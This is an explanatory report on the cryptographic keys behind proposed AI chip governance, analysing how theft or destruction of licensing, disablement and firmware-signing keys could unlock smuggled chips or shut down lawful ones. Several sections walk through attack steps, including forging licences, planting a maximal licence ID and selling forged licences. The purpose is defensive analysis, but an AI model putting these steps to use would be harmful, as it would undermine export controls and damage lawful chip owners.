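# Theft and Compromise of AI Chip Governance Keys

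## What are AI chip governance keys, and what does each one control?

An AI chip governance key is a private cryptographic key whose signatures determine whether an AI chip runs, or under what rules. AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI systems. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, but smugglers have still carried chips into China. In response, some researchers have proposed putting the control inside the chip. Such a chip would work only while it held a recent permission signed by a regulator, so a stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop working.

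Whoever holds the key behind those permissions decides which chips run. The key is a large number, a few dozen bytes long in common modern schemes, and a copy works as well as the original. As of December 2026, no government is known to require such a mechanism, and keys for licensing chips exist only in published designs. But chipmakers already hold one powerful governance key, which they use to sign the low-level software that a chip loads at start-up.

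### Keys, signatures and secure boot

Public-key cryptography gives each user two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, the owner uses the message and the private key to calculate a signature, a short block of data that travels with the message. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so changing a single digit makes it fail. Calculating the private key from the public key is possible in principle, but designers choose the mathematics so that it would take an unworkable amount of computing.

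A signature shows who approved a message but does not hide its contents. A permission for a chip only needs to show who approved it, so a regulator could send one over an open network or on a memory stick. An eavesdropper who read it would learn nothing that helped to forge the next one.

Chipmakers use the same technique to protect firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions. With secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time it starts, and stops if the check fails. Secure boot alone would still accept old firmware with a known flaw, because the signature on it remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter inside the chip that records the lowest acceptable firmware version and can only go up.

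A chip can also hold its own private key, called the device key, and use it to sign a report about its identity, software or condition. Such a report is called an attestation. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys and can tell from the signature which chip produced the report.

### A licence checked by firmware

The idea of "offline licensing", or rationing computing power with signed permissions, comes from two January 2024 reports: *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and a RAND Corporation study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a deliberately minimal design that a firmware update could add to chips customers already have.

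The licence in this design is a small file that names the chip it is for, carries its own ID number, and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, the licensing key. Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The design does not check what the chip is computing.

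After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for a licence and makes four checks:

1. The device ID in the licence must match the chip's own.
2. The licence ID must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. The allowance must be a reasonable number (a negative one, for instance, fails).
4. The signature must match the regulator's public key.

If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does not compute. If one passes, the chip records the licence ID so that the owner cannot reuse the file, then adds the allowance to an internal meter and runs normally. The meter counts down as the clock ticks, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. Owners could load several licences in advance so that an approved data centre need not stop between them, but switching a chip off forfeits whatever remains on the current licence.

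If the chip records used licences in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory, use a licence, then restore the old copy and use the licence again. Petrie prefers to record each licence in eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn once and never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare, which limits how many licences it can accept in its lifetime, so each licence would have to last longer. Petrie also sketches an alternative in which the chip generates random data at start-up and waits for the regulator to sign it. This removes the need for a record but requires a new exchange with the regulator every time the chip starts.

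Petrie leaves open which body should issue licences but argues that it should probably not be the chipmaker, which might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. The chipmaker could still deliver the licences from its existing servers. It could also override the regulator's licensing key, because the chip reads the regulator's public key from its firmware, and only the chipmaker's signature protects the firmware from alteration. Anyone with the firmware-signing key could therefore substitute a different public key or remove the licence check.

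Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Petrie also inferred that Nvidia's H100 chip has the essential features, because Nvidia's public description lists secure boot, rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. Petrie made these estimates without access to the chip's internal architecture, and Nvidia does not state in its documents how much secure memory the H100 has free for recording licences. Petrie accepts that a firmware lock would be open to physical attacks, and relies on those attacks being expensive to repeat across thousands of chips.

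### Thousands of locks in one chip

A firmware lock has a single point of failure, so an attacker who defeats one check unlocks the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to avoid this by spreading the check across thousands of "security blocks" on each chip, small circuits that work independently. Each block would do a minor but essential job, such as steering packets of data left or right, and would do it only when authorised. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary logic interspersed with them. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100.

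The exchange begins when the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence valid for one nonce and returns it. The block then checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance. That allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work.

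Because of the nonce, the block does not need to keep a record of used licences. An old licence does not work because it answers a nonce the block no longer presents, and a 128-bit nonce is extremely unlikely to repeat. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion past licences. The inputs for that total (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, two licences per block per day, five years) actually give 3.65 trillion, so the chance is about ten times smaller.

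The same inputs imply two billion signed licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. An authority could sign a month's worth of the 2024 licences in one sitting and lock the key away again. Under the 2025 design, the licensing key would have to be in use around the clock unless engineers found a way to cover many nonces with one signature.

In the 2025 design, the manufacturer builds the authoriser's public key into the circuit itself. A firmware update could not replace it, so the firmware-signing key loses much of the power it has in the earlier design. The main blocks store no secrets, so an attacker who scans the circuitry finds nothing that could be used to sign licences. Petrie suggests adding some blocks of other types in case public-key cryptography fails. One type would share a secret key with the authoriser, and another would share a long list of secret bits and reveal a few of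 them with each licence. The authoriser would have to keep a copy of every chip's secrets for those blocks, so a thief would look for that database as well as the authoriser's private key.

This design exists only on paper. New chips take years to develop and longer to replace the old ones. The blocks would also require cooperation from the companies that design the leading chips, and a flaw in them could stop a legitimate owner's work.

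### Why the designs withhold permission

A regulator using either design would disable a chip by not sending it permission to keep running. A signed order to stop would have to reach the chip, and a smuggler can keep the chip off the internet, in a shielded room, at an address nobody knows. Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to such a chip. When a chip needs permission to run, its owner wants the message to arrive and will take the trouble to deliver it. Engineers call this kind of design a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

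Honest users' chips also stop if their licences fail to arrive for some innocent reason. Petrie therefore proposes making each licence last long enough, perhaps days, for the authoriser to repair a broken connection or send licences by another route.

The holder of a disablement key would sign commands for a chip to stop or slow down, and a chip that never received one would keep running. Neither of Petrie's designs contains such a key. It would work best on chips whose owners keep them online, which large commercial data centres are far more likely to do than smugglers. A thief could use a disablement key to forge commands that stop chips, whereas a stolen licensing key would let them forge licences that allow chips to run.

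The table lists the four keys. The device key differs from the other three because its signatures provide evidence about a chip but don't authorize anything.

| Key | Who would hold it | What its signature does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing key | A regulator, or several regulators signing together | Grants a limited amount of use to one chip (2024 design) or one security block (2025 design) | Proposed only |
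| Disablement key | A regulator or the chipmaker, depending on the scheme | Orders a chip to stop or slow down | Hypothetical; absent from both of Petrie's designs |
| Firmware-signing key | The chipmaker | Approves the software a chip accepts at start-up, including the licence check in the 2024 design | In use |
| Device key | The individual chip; the chipmaker keeps the matching public key | Proves which chip is reporting and what state it is in | An existing technique, which the 2024 design borrows |

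### What exists in December 2026

Companies and lawmakers have so far concentrated on the more modest goal of finding out where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia's stated aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and it uses server-reported data and communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be.

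Delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives two milliseconds after the query was sent, the machine that replied is at most 300 kilometres away. Slow network equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer, provided that the right chip is answering. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

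The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would put checks of this general kind into American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, as the Office of Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican behind the House bill, announced in *UNANIMOUS*. Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law, and negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill.

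The wording may therefore change, but a detailed version has been public since the summer. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it for the House defence bill on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, one that allows reliable verification of whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The term is broader than it sounds. Any of these could qualify:

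- periodic audits or inventories on site
- periodic statements from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks in which a chip answers a "ping" from a trusted server
- another method that the department finds convincing

The company "attestations" in the bill are assurances from a business and involve no signature by a chip. A government could satisfy the whole requirement with inspectors and paperwork. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for this and other reasons, noting that inspections are optional and need not be unannounced, and that the one-year deadline was 180 days in the original bill.

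The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has questioned whether the technical option would work, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But less than three weeks later, the company decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on its customers, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

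The bill has retreated on kill switches. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version would have told the Commerce Department to assess whether chips also needed mechanisms that could degrade their performance or shut them off. Under the June text, nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the equivalent clause in the March version as ensuring that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June wording is weaker than that, because it limits what Congress would order but does not ban kill switches. Another line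 in the same list preserves the department's existing powers under export-control law. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then choose to require them.

Neither the Act in this form nor Fleet Intelligence would create a licensing key or a disablement key. A location check produces information, and people then decide how to respond, such as by opening an investigation or refusing the next sale. The chip keeps running in the meantime. The device key matters most for such a check, because a ping shows only that some machine answered from a certain distance, and a signature is needed to show which one. A smuggler who extracted that key could have another machine answer at the approved address while the real chip ran elsewhere, but could not use the key to license or shut down any other chip.

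## What could a thief do with a stolen licensing key?

A thief with a copy of a licensing key could sign unlimited licences, and every chip that trusts the key would accept them because the signatures would be valid. Petrie describes key theft as a complete bypass of the off-switch. But the stolen key would not give the thief any chips or a way to log in to somebody else's data centre, and the chips in an approved data centre are already running. The thief would gain computing power only from chips that they or their customers can access and that would otherwise have stopped.

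### The case of 10,000 diverted chips

Suppose a group buys 10,000 H100s through a front company, obtains licences in the company's name, and then moves the chips somewhere they are not allowed. An inspector finds them missing, and the regulator stops issuing licences. The number of chips is realistic. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, lists an alleged case involving the cloud company Aperia in Singapore and about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Petrie also sets out to prevent misuse on this scale.

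Under the 2024 firmware design, with Petrie's example licence, each chip can run for less than eight more days. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the group can perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> more operations before its chips halt. For comparison, regulatory proposals often suggest 10<sup>25</sup> operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*).

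Then the group steals the licensing key, and does the following:

1. It reads the device ID from each chip. Petrie intends owners to be able to do this, since they need the ID to apply for a licence.
2. It writes a licence for each chip, with the right device ID, a licence ID one higher than the last, and an allowance that the firmware will consider reasonable.
3. It signs the files with the stolen key and loads them.
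4. Each chip makes its usual four checks. All four succeed, and the chip carries on.

Renewing every licence once takes 10,000 signatures, and a year of renewals takes about 475,000, which an ordinary computer could produce in minutes. The group would still face some of the design's limits. For example, if a chip records used licences in eFuses and has room for 100 more, licences of this length would last it about two years. But the chips would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month, and could do more than ten times that in a year.

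The stolen key lets the group run 10,000 chips that it could not run under a working licensing scheme, but it could have run them without stealing anything if licensing had never existed. Leaving aside any use of the key to stop other people's chips, the theft mainly removes protection that licensing had added, and it leaves the world worse off than if licensing had never existed only where people have come to rely on the scheme.

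### Why device IDs and nonces do not stop forgery

Device IDs stop an owner from copying a genuine licence to other chips, and licence IDs or nonces stop them from using it twice. A thief with the key does not need to do either, because they can make a new licence for every chip and every request.

The thief does not have to guess the numbers, because whoever holds the chip can supply them. An outsider can produce every part of a licence except the signature, and the stolen key lets the thief produce that too.

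The 2025 design has many security blocks, so the thief would have to produce more signatures. At Petrie's illustrative figures, 10,000 chips would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second. One ordinary server could keep up, and the thief could install it in the same building as the chips.

Nonces do limit someone who gains brief access to the regulator's signing equipment but fails to copy the key. Licence IDs in the 2024 design are predictable, so that person could sign years of licences in advance. Under the 2025 design, they could sign only for nonces that the chips had already generated.

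Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only some of the chips. This would probably hamper a dealer whose customers own chips from many batches more than it would hamper a group that bought all its chips in one order.

### Stealing the key or attacking the chips

The group could try to defeat the locks on the chips instead. One method is glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the voltage or fires a laser at the circuit so that it skips a check. Another is to rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Once the group had a working method, it would still have to use that method on each of the 10,000 chips, and would probably destroy some of them.

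A single stolen key would save the group from having to disable its chips' security blocks by editing their circuits. The 2025 design is meant to make such editing hopeless. With 1,000 blocks per chip, disabling most of them across the group's chips would take more than five million successful edits, on circuits with features too fine for most common ion-beam tools to resolve.

The 2024 firmware lock is much weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), one of several studies of how countries could check each other's AI development, rates firmware licences on current chips as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It suggests adding security cameras or other ways to reveal tampering, but those require access to the site, which a regulator does not have when the chips are missing. A state with a good laboratory might therefore find the chips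 easier to attack than the key. As engineers make the chips harder to break, stealing the key becomes more attractive by comparison.

### How many chips could a key unlock?

A licence forged with a stolen key would unlock no chips today, because no chip is known to require one. Smugglers have probably already taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, but those chips run without a licence, and their holders would have no reason to install firmware that demanded one. The evidence on smuggling can show how many chips might depend on forged licences if new chips required licences and smuggling continued.

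There is now little dispute that chips are smuggled, but the total is much less certain. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). US prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

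Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so the estimated number of chips is about 466,000. The chip count is more useful here because each chip needs its own licences, regardless of speed. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimates about 280,000 chips, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000.

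The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up alleged cases of diversion, reduced the sum to account for doubtful allegations, and scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. Then they estimated the number of sellers in China and how many chips each one handles. The two medians were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. But nobody knows the true detection rate, and Epoch AI based its assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

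China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI's figures for the largest alleged case imply a price of roughly $31,000 per chip, at which $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 chips.

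Individual smuggling schemes vary widely in size. Taiwanese prosecutors charged executives from Nvidia, the server maker Supermicro and several local firms over 130 servers, according to the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 1,000 chips. The largest case on Epoch AI's list involves around 80,000.

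The next largest case is disputed. According to Grunewald, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's auditors initially failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and a criminal investigation is under way.

If every new chip had required a licence and smuggling had continued at its estimated 2025 pace, about 560,000 smuggled chips would have depended on forged licences after two years. The number would probably be lower while the key was still safe, because fewer people would buy smuggled chips that were going to stop working. Demand could recover once word spread that forged licences were available.

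A stolen key that unlocked smuggled chips would matter far more to their buyers than one would expect from Nvidia's sales figures. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power, though only about 3% of the world's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware).

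### Selling licences

A thief who has no chips could sell licences to people who do. A buyer would send a list of device IDs or nonces, and the thief would return signed files. Customers would be easy to find, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI cites newspaper investigations that found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, one with typical orders of 200 or 300 chips and another with a single order of 2,000.

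A thief could use the key to forge licences and sell them. The chips' security features would stop a customer from copying a licence to a second chip or using it twice, so customers would have to keep buying new ones. The thief would do better to sell licences than the key itself, since anyone who bought the key could sell licences too.

A thief could charge a high price for licences, because an advanced chip is nearly worthless to its holder without one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 280,000 chips to China in 2025, which would have cost about $7 billion at the $25,000 per chip implied by the Aperia case. A thief could capture only part of that value, and each new customer would increase the risk of exposure. Still, with this much money at stake, a licensing key would probably interest criminals who had no use for AI chips themselves.

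### Misplaced trust in licensing

In the example, the regulator's records would show 10,000 missing chips with expired licences. Officials who trusted the system might conclude that the chips had stopped working and move their investigators to other cases. Analysts could make the same mistake and leave smuggled chips out of their estimates of a rival's computing power. No government has run such a scheme, so there is no record of how regulators behave under one, but there are reasons to expect them to trust it too much.

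Good evidence of a chip's security is hard to get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that companies appear to design most high-performance chips without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supports further testing of location checks, which governments are closer to adopting, but its *Tracking AI Chips* warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

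The larger danger is that governments would relax other controls. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export rules currently exclude. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has presented on-chip mechanisms as an alternative to far-reaching export controls (CNAS 2024). Suppose a government allowed 50,000 more chips to go to these excluded customers because it could always withhold the chips' licences. If the customers later obtained the key, the government could not recall the chips. Including the 10,000 smuggled chips, 60,000 would then be running outside its control, compared with 10,000 if it had kept its export ban and never introduced licensing.

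Governments could avoid much of this by keeping their existing bans. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes to leave current controls in place and extend them only to chips that lack certified security features. A stolen key would still undermine the case for exempting certified chips, but it would not allow sales that current controls already block.

Trust in licensing would matter most during an international pause in AI development. Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button", which would halt the largest training runs worldwide. If other developers stopped, a group that used a stolen key to keep 10,000 chips running could gain ground on competitors that had far more chips but were keeping to the agreement.

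## How could stolen or destroyed keys shut chips down?

A thief with a stolen disablement key could order chips to stop, which would mainly hurt lawful owners. A stolen licensing key, by contrast, mainly helps people who hold chips they should not have. An attacker could also stop chips without forging a message, by destroying every copy of a licensing key. Nobody could then issue new licences, and chips would halt as their current ones ran out.

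### Forged stop commands

Suppose a chip is built to shut down when it receives a command that names its device ID and is signed with a regulator's key. A thief with that key could sign the same command, but would still have to deliver it, perhaps by breaking into the servers that send the regulator's commands or into the data centre's network. If the chip accepted only commands containing a fresh nonce, a one-time number it had just issued, the thief would need two-way contact with the chip to get the nonce and send back the signed command.

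The thief would also need the device IDs of the chips to shut down. The chipmaker or the regulator would probably keep a list of these IDs, which an intruder could steal along with the key. A design that let one command address every chip would be more dangerous, because the thief wouldn't need the list. Lawful owners' chips would be easier to reach than smugglers' chips, because lawful owners usually keep theirs online.

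*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a proposal to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks or enforces rules. In some versions, trying to open the case would blow many microscopic fuses and make the chip permanently unusable. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A thief with a disablement key could therefore stop a chip but could not destroy it by blowing the fuses.

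A regulator that still had its own copy of the key could sign commands to restart the chips, if the design allowed restarts. The thief could then stop them again, and the stopping and restarting could continue until the owners cut the channel or the chips switched to a new key.

A licensing key gives a thief less direct power over other people's chips, because a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. Petrie's 2024 design rejects negative allowances, which a thief could otherwise issue to use up a chip's remaining allowance.

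### Destroying the licensing key

A system "fails closed" if it blocks use when part of it breaks. Licensing has to fail closed because otherwise a smuggler could unlock a chip by cutting off its supply of licences. Petrie lists deleting the licensing keys as one of the attacks on the 2025 design, and warns that doing so would permanently disable the chips.

Once the key was gone, chips would stop at different times. Under the 2024 design, the example licence lasts just under eight days, so if renewals were spread evenly, about 13% of chips would stop each day. Owners with stored spare licences could keep their chips running for longer. Chips with the 2025 design would be more fragile, because the allowance in each security block resets to zero whenever the power comes on. Without the key, a brief power cut would stop every such chip in a data centre.

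Recovery depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. Under the 2024 design, the chipmaker could release firmware with a new public key. Under the 2025 design, the public key is fixed in the circuit, so the chips would be useless unless the designers had built in a spare key.

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup is also another place from which the key could be stolen, though regulators could reduce this risk by splitting the key among several holders. An attacker might copy the key and then erase every other copy, leaving lawful chip owners dependent on the attacker for licences.

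Under flexHEG, the rules that a chip enforces could expire too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe firmware that lasts perhaps three months, after which the device locks down unless it has received an update. A small group of major states or blocs would all have to sign each update, so any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and would stop them by accident if it lost its key. Aarne and Petrie particularly worry about a state that secretly bypasses the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else's.

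One proposed remedy is to let some fraction of the group extend the life of the current firmware. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old firmware for its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three signatures, two members could make demands of the third by threatening to withhold theirs.

An attacker who could not reach the key might instead block the delivery of licences. Petrie's backup routes include satellite links and couriers with storage devices. A courier could just bring in licences for the 2024 design, but the 2025 design would first require someone to carry about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the data centre, which may worry owners who isolate their machines to prevent leaks.

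### A forged licence that blocks all later ones

A thief might also be able to use a stolen licensing key to shut chips down. This attack is an inference from Petrie's 2024 design, which requires each licence ID to be higher than any the chip has used before. Nobody has demonstrated it, since no such chip exists.

Suppose the ID is a 32-bit number, so that the highest possible value is 4,294,967,295, and the chip's last licence was number 57. The attack would go as follows:

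1. The thief signs a licence for the chip with the ID 4,294,967,295 and an allowance of one clock cycle.
2. The thief gets the file into the chip's licence memory.
3. When the current allowance runs out, the chip checks the file. The device ID matches, the licence ID is higher than 57, the allowance is not negative and the signature is valid.
4. The chip records the new ID, runs for one cycle and asks for another licence.
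5. The regulator sends licence 58. The chip rejects it because 58 is too low, and will reject every other licence for the same reason.

The thief could plant these files days before they took effect. If chipmakers distributed licences from their existing servers, an intruder on those servers could reach many chips in one batch.

Software engineers call this problem a "fast-forward attack". The Update Framework is a widely used system for protecting software updates, and its *Security* documentation describes an attacker who sets a version number so high that a computer can never accept another update. The framework handles this by having computers delete certain stored version numbers once the publisher has replaced the compromised keys.

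A chip could recover in the same way only if it could erase its record of used licences. Petrie prefers to store that record in eFuses, which can't be restored once burnt, so the damage would be hard to undo. The chipmaker might have to release firmware that ignored the burnt eFuses and kept a new record somewhere less secure.

The rules for securing internet routing had a related gap. Under these rules, publishers must give each signed list of files a higher number than the last. A draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, noted that the number had a maximum but that the rules did not cover what should happen when a publisher reached it. *Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Manifest Number Handling* (Harrison, Michaelson and Snijders, 2026) supplied the missing rule in May 2026.

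A simple defence is for the chip to accept only the next number in the sequence, as The Update Framework does for its most important file. But if a chip had only 100 eFuses left, a thief could still use them up with 100 consecutive licences of one cycle each. The chip would also need to reject very short licences. If every licence had to last at least a week, using up 100 eFuses would take almost two years.

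The main 2025 design avoids the problem because its blocks use random nonces and do not compare licence IDs. Petrie also sketches a variant for designers who do not trust random number generators. Each block in that variant permanently records every licence it uses, with room for about 2,000. A thief could fill that memory with forged licences. One ruined block might be enough to spoil the chip's work, even though unlocking the chip would require defeating most of its blocks.

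### A forged licence that demands impossible firmware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes licences that would also make owners install updates. Each licence would set a minimum firmware version, and a chip with an older version would not run. Without this minimum, an owner could keep using old firmware with looser rules.

A thief could therefore use a stolen licensing key to require firmware that does not exist, though this is also an inference, and the thief would again need a way to deliver the licence. If the latest version were 12 and the thief signed a licence with a minimum of 9,999, the chip would treat its firmware as too old and stop, and the owner would have no update to install.

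The paper leaves open whether a chip would keep the minimum after receiving another licence. If it did not, a genuine licence would restart it. If the chip kept the highest minimum it had received, the chipmaker could get it running again by releasing the same firmware under the number 9,999. But if a thief chose the highest number the chip could store, no higher number would be left for later versions, and the chipmaker could no longer use rollback protection to retire flawed firmware on that chip.

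A designer could prevent this by requiring proof that the new firmware exists, such as the chipmaker's signature on it. The thief would then need the firmware-signing key as well.

### Comparing the keys

The table assumes that a single key performs each function and that chips have no spare key built in.

| Key | What happens | Who is harmed | How fast | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing key | Theft | Anyone who relies on diverted chips stopping; lawful owners if the thief can exploit a flaw in the licence rules | As soon as chips use forged licences | Only if chips can learn to trust a new key |
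| | Destruction | All owners of licensed chips | Within days, or at the next restart in the 2025 design | Yes in the 2024 design; no in the 2025 design |
| | Blocked delivery | Owners who cannot receive licences | Within days, or at the next restart in the 2025 design | Yes, once licences arrive |
| Disablement key | Theft | Lawful owners whose chips the thief can reach | On delivery | Yes, if chips accept a restart command |
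| | Destruction | The regulator, which cannot stop more chips; owners waiting for a restart command | At once | Only if chips can learn to trust a new key |
| | Blocked delivery | The regulator | At once | Yes, once commands arrive |
| Firmware-signing key | Theft | Owners whose chips load malicious firmware | At the next restart after installation | Depends on what the firmware does |
| | Destruction | All owners, who stop receiving fixes | Slowly, or within months if firmware expires | Probably not |
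| | Blocked delivery | Owners who cannot receive updates | Slowly, or within months if firmware expires | Yes, once updates arrive |
| Device key | Theft | Anyone who relies on that chip's reports | At the next false report | Yes, by no longer trusting that chip's reports |
| | Destruction | The owner of that chip | At the next check | Only if the chipmaker can give the chip a new key |
| | Blocked delivery | The owner, who cannot show where the chip is | At the next check | Yes, once reports arrive |

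### The attack on Viasat's modems

Attackers have already used a management system to disable tens of thousands of devices, though these were satellite modems, not AI chips. The attack hit the KA-SAT network, owned by the American company Viasat, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports collected in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

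Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains how attackers disabled its customers' modems. They used a misconfigured VPN device to get remote access to the part of the network that staff used for management. From there they moved to the systems that controlled the modems, and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, so the modems could no longer join the network. Large numbers dropped off within about 45 minutes. Most of the modems that had been online in Ukraine stopped working, as did many elsewhere in Europe.

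An independent researcher later confirmed the overwriting by copying the memory of an attacked modem and comparing it with that of a working one (Reversemode, *Viasat incident*, 2022).

The attackers do not seem to have needed a stolen key. Viasat reported no key theft and found no evidence that the attackers had used its normal firmware update process. If the modems had required a signature from an offline key before executing a destructive command, network access alone would not have been enough. A disablement key kept on a management server, ready for use at any time, would have offered much less protection.

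A factory reset could restore the modems, but they were in customers' homes, and Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones. It had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Replacing 30,000 H100 chips would cost $750 million at $25,000 each, the price that the Aperia case implies. Data centres have technicians on site, so they could probably reset chips faster than Viasat's customers could replace their modems, if the chips allowed a reset.

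The attack affected only one consumer section of Viasat's network, and the company's government customers kept their service. Separate keys and delivery systems for different groups of chips could limit damage in a similar way.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection against a destroyed key or a blocked channel is to make licences last longer, but this also helps smugglers. An authority that wanted three months to recover from a disaster would have to issue three-month licences. In that time, 10,000 diverted H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the commonly proposed threshold for extra scrutiny. A regulator could reduce the problem by reserving long licences for data centres that it inspects often. Long licences would not stop a forged disablement command.

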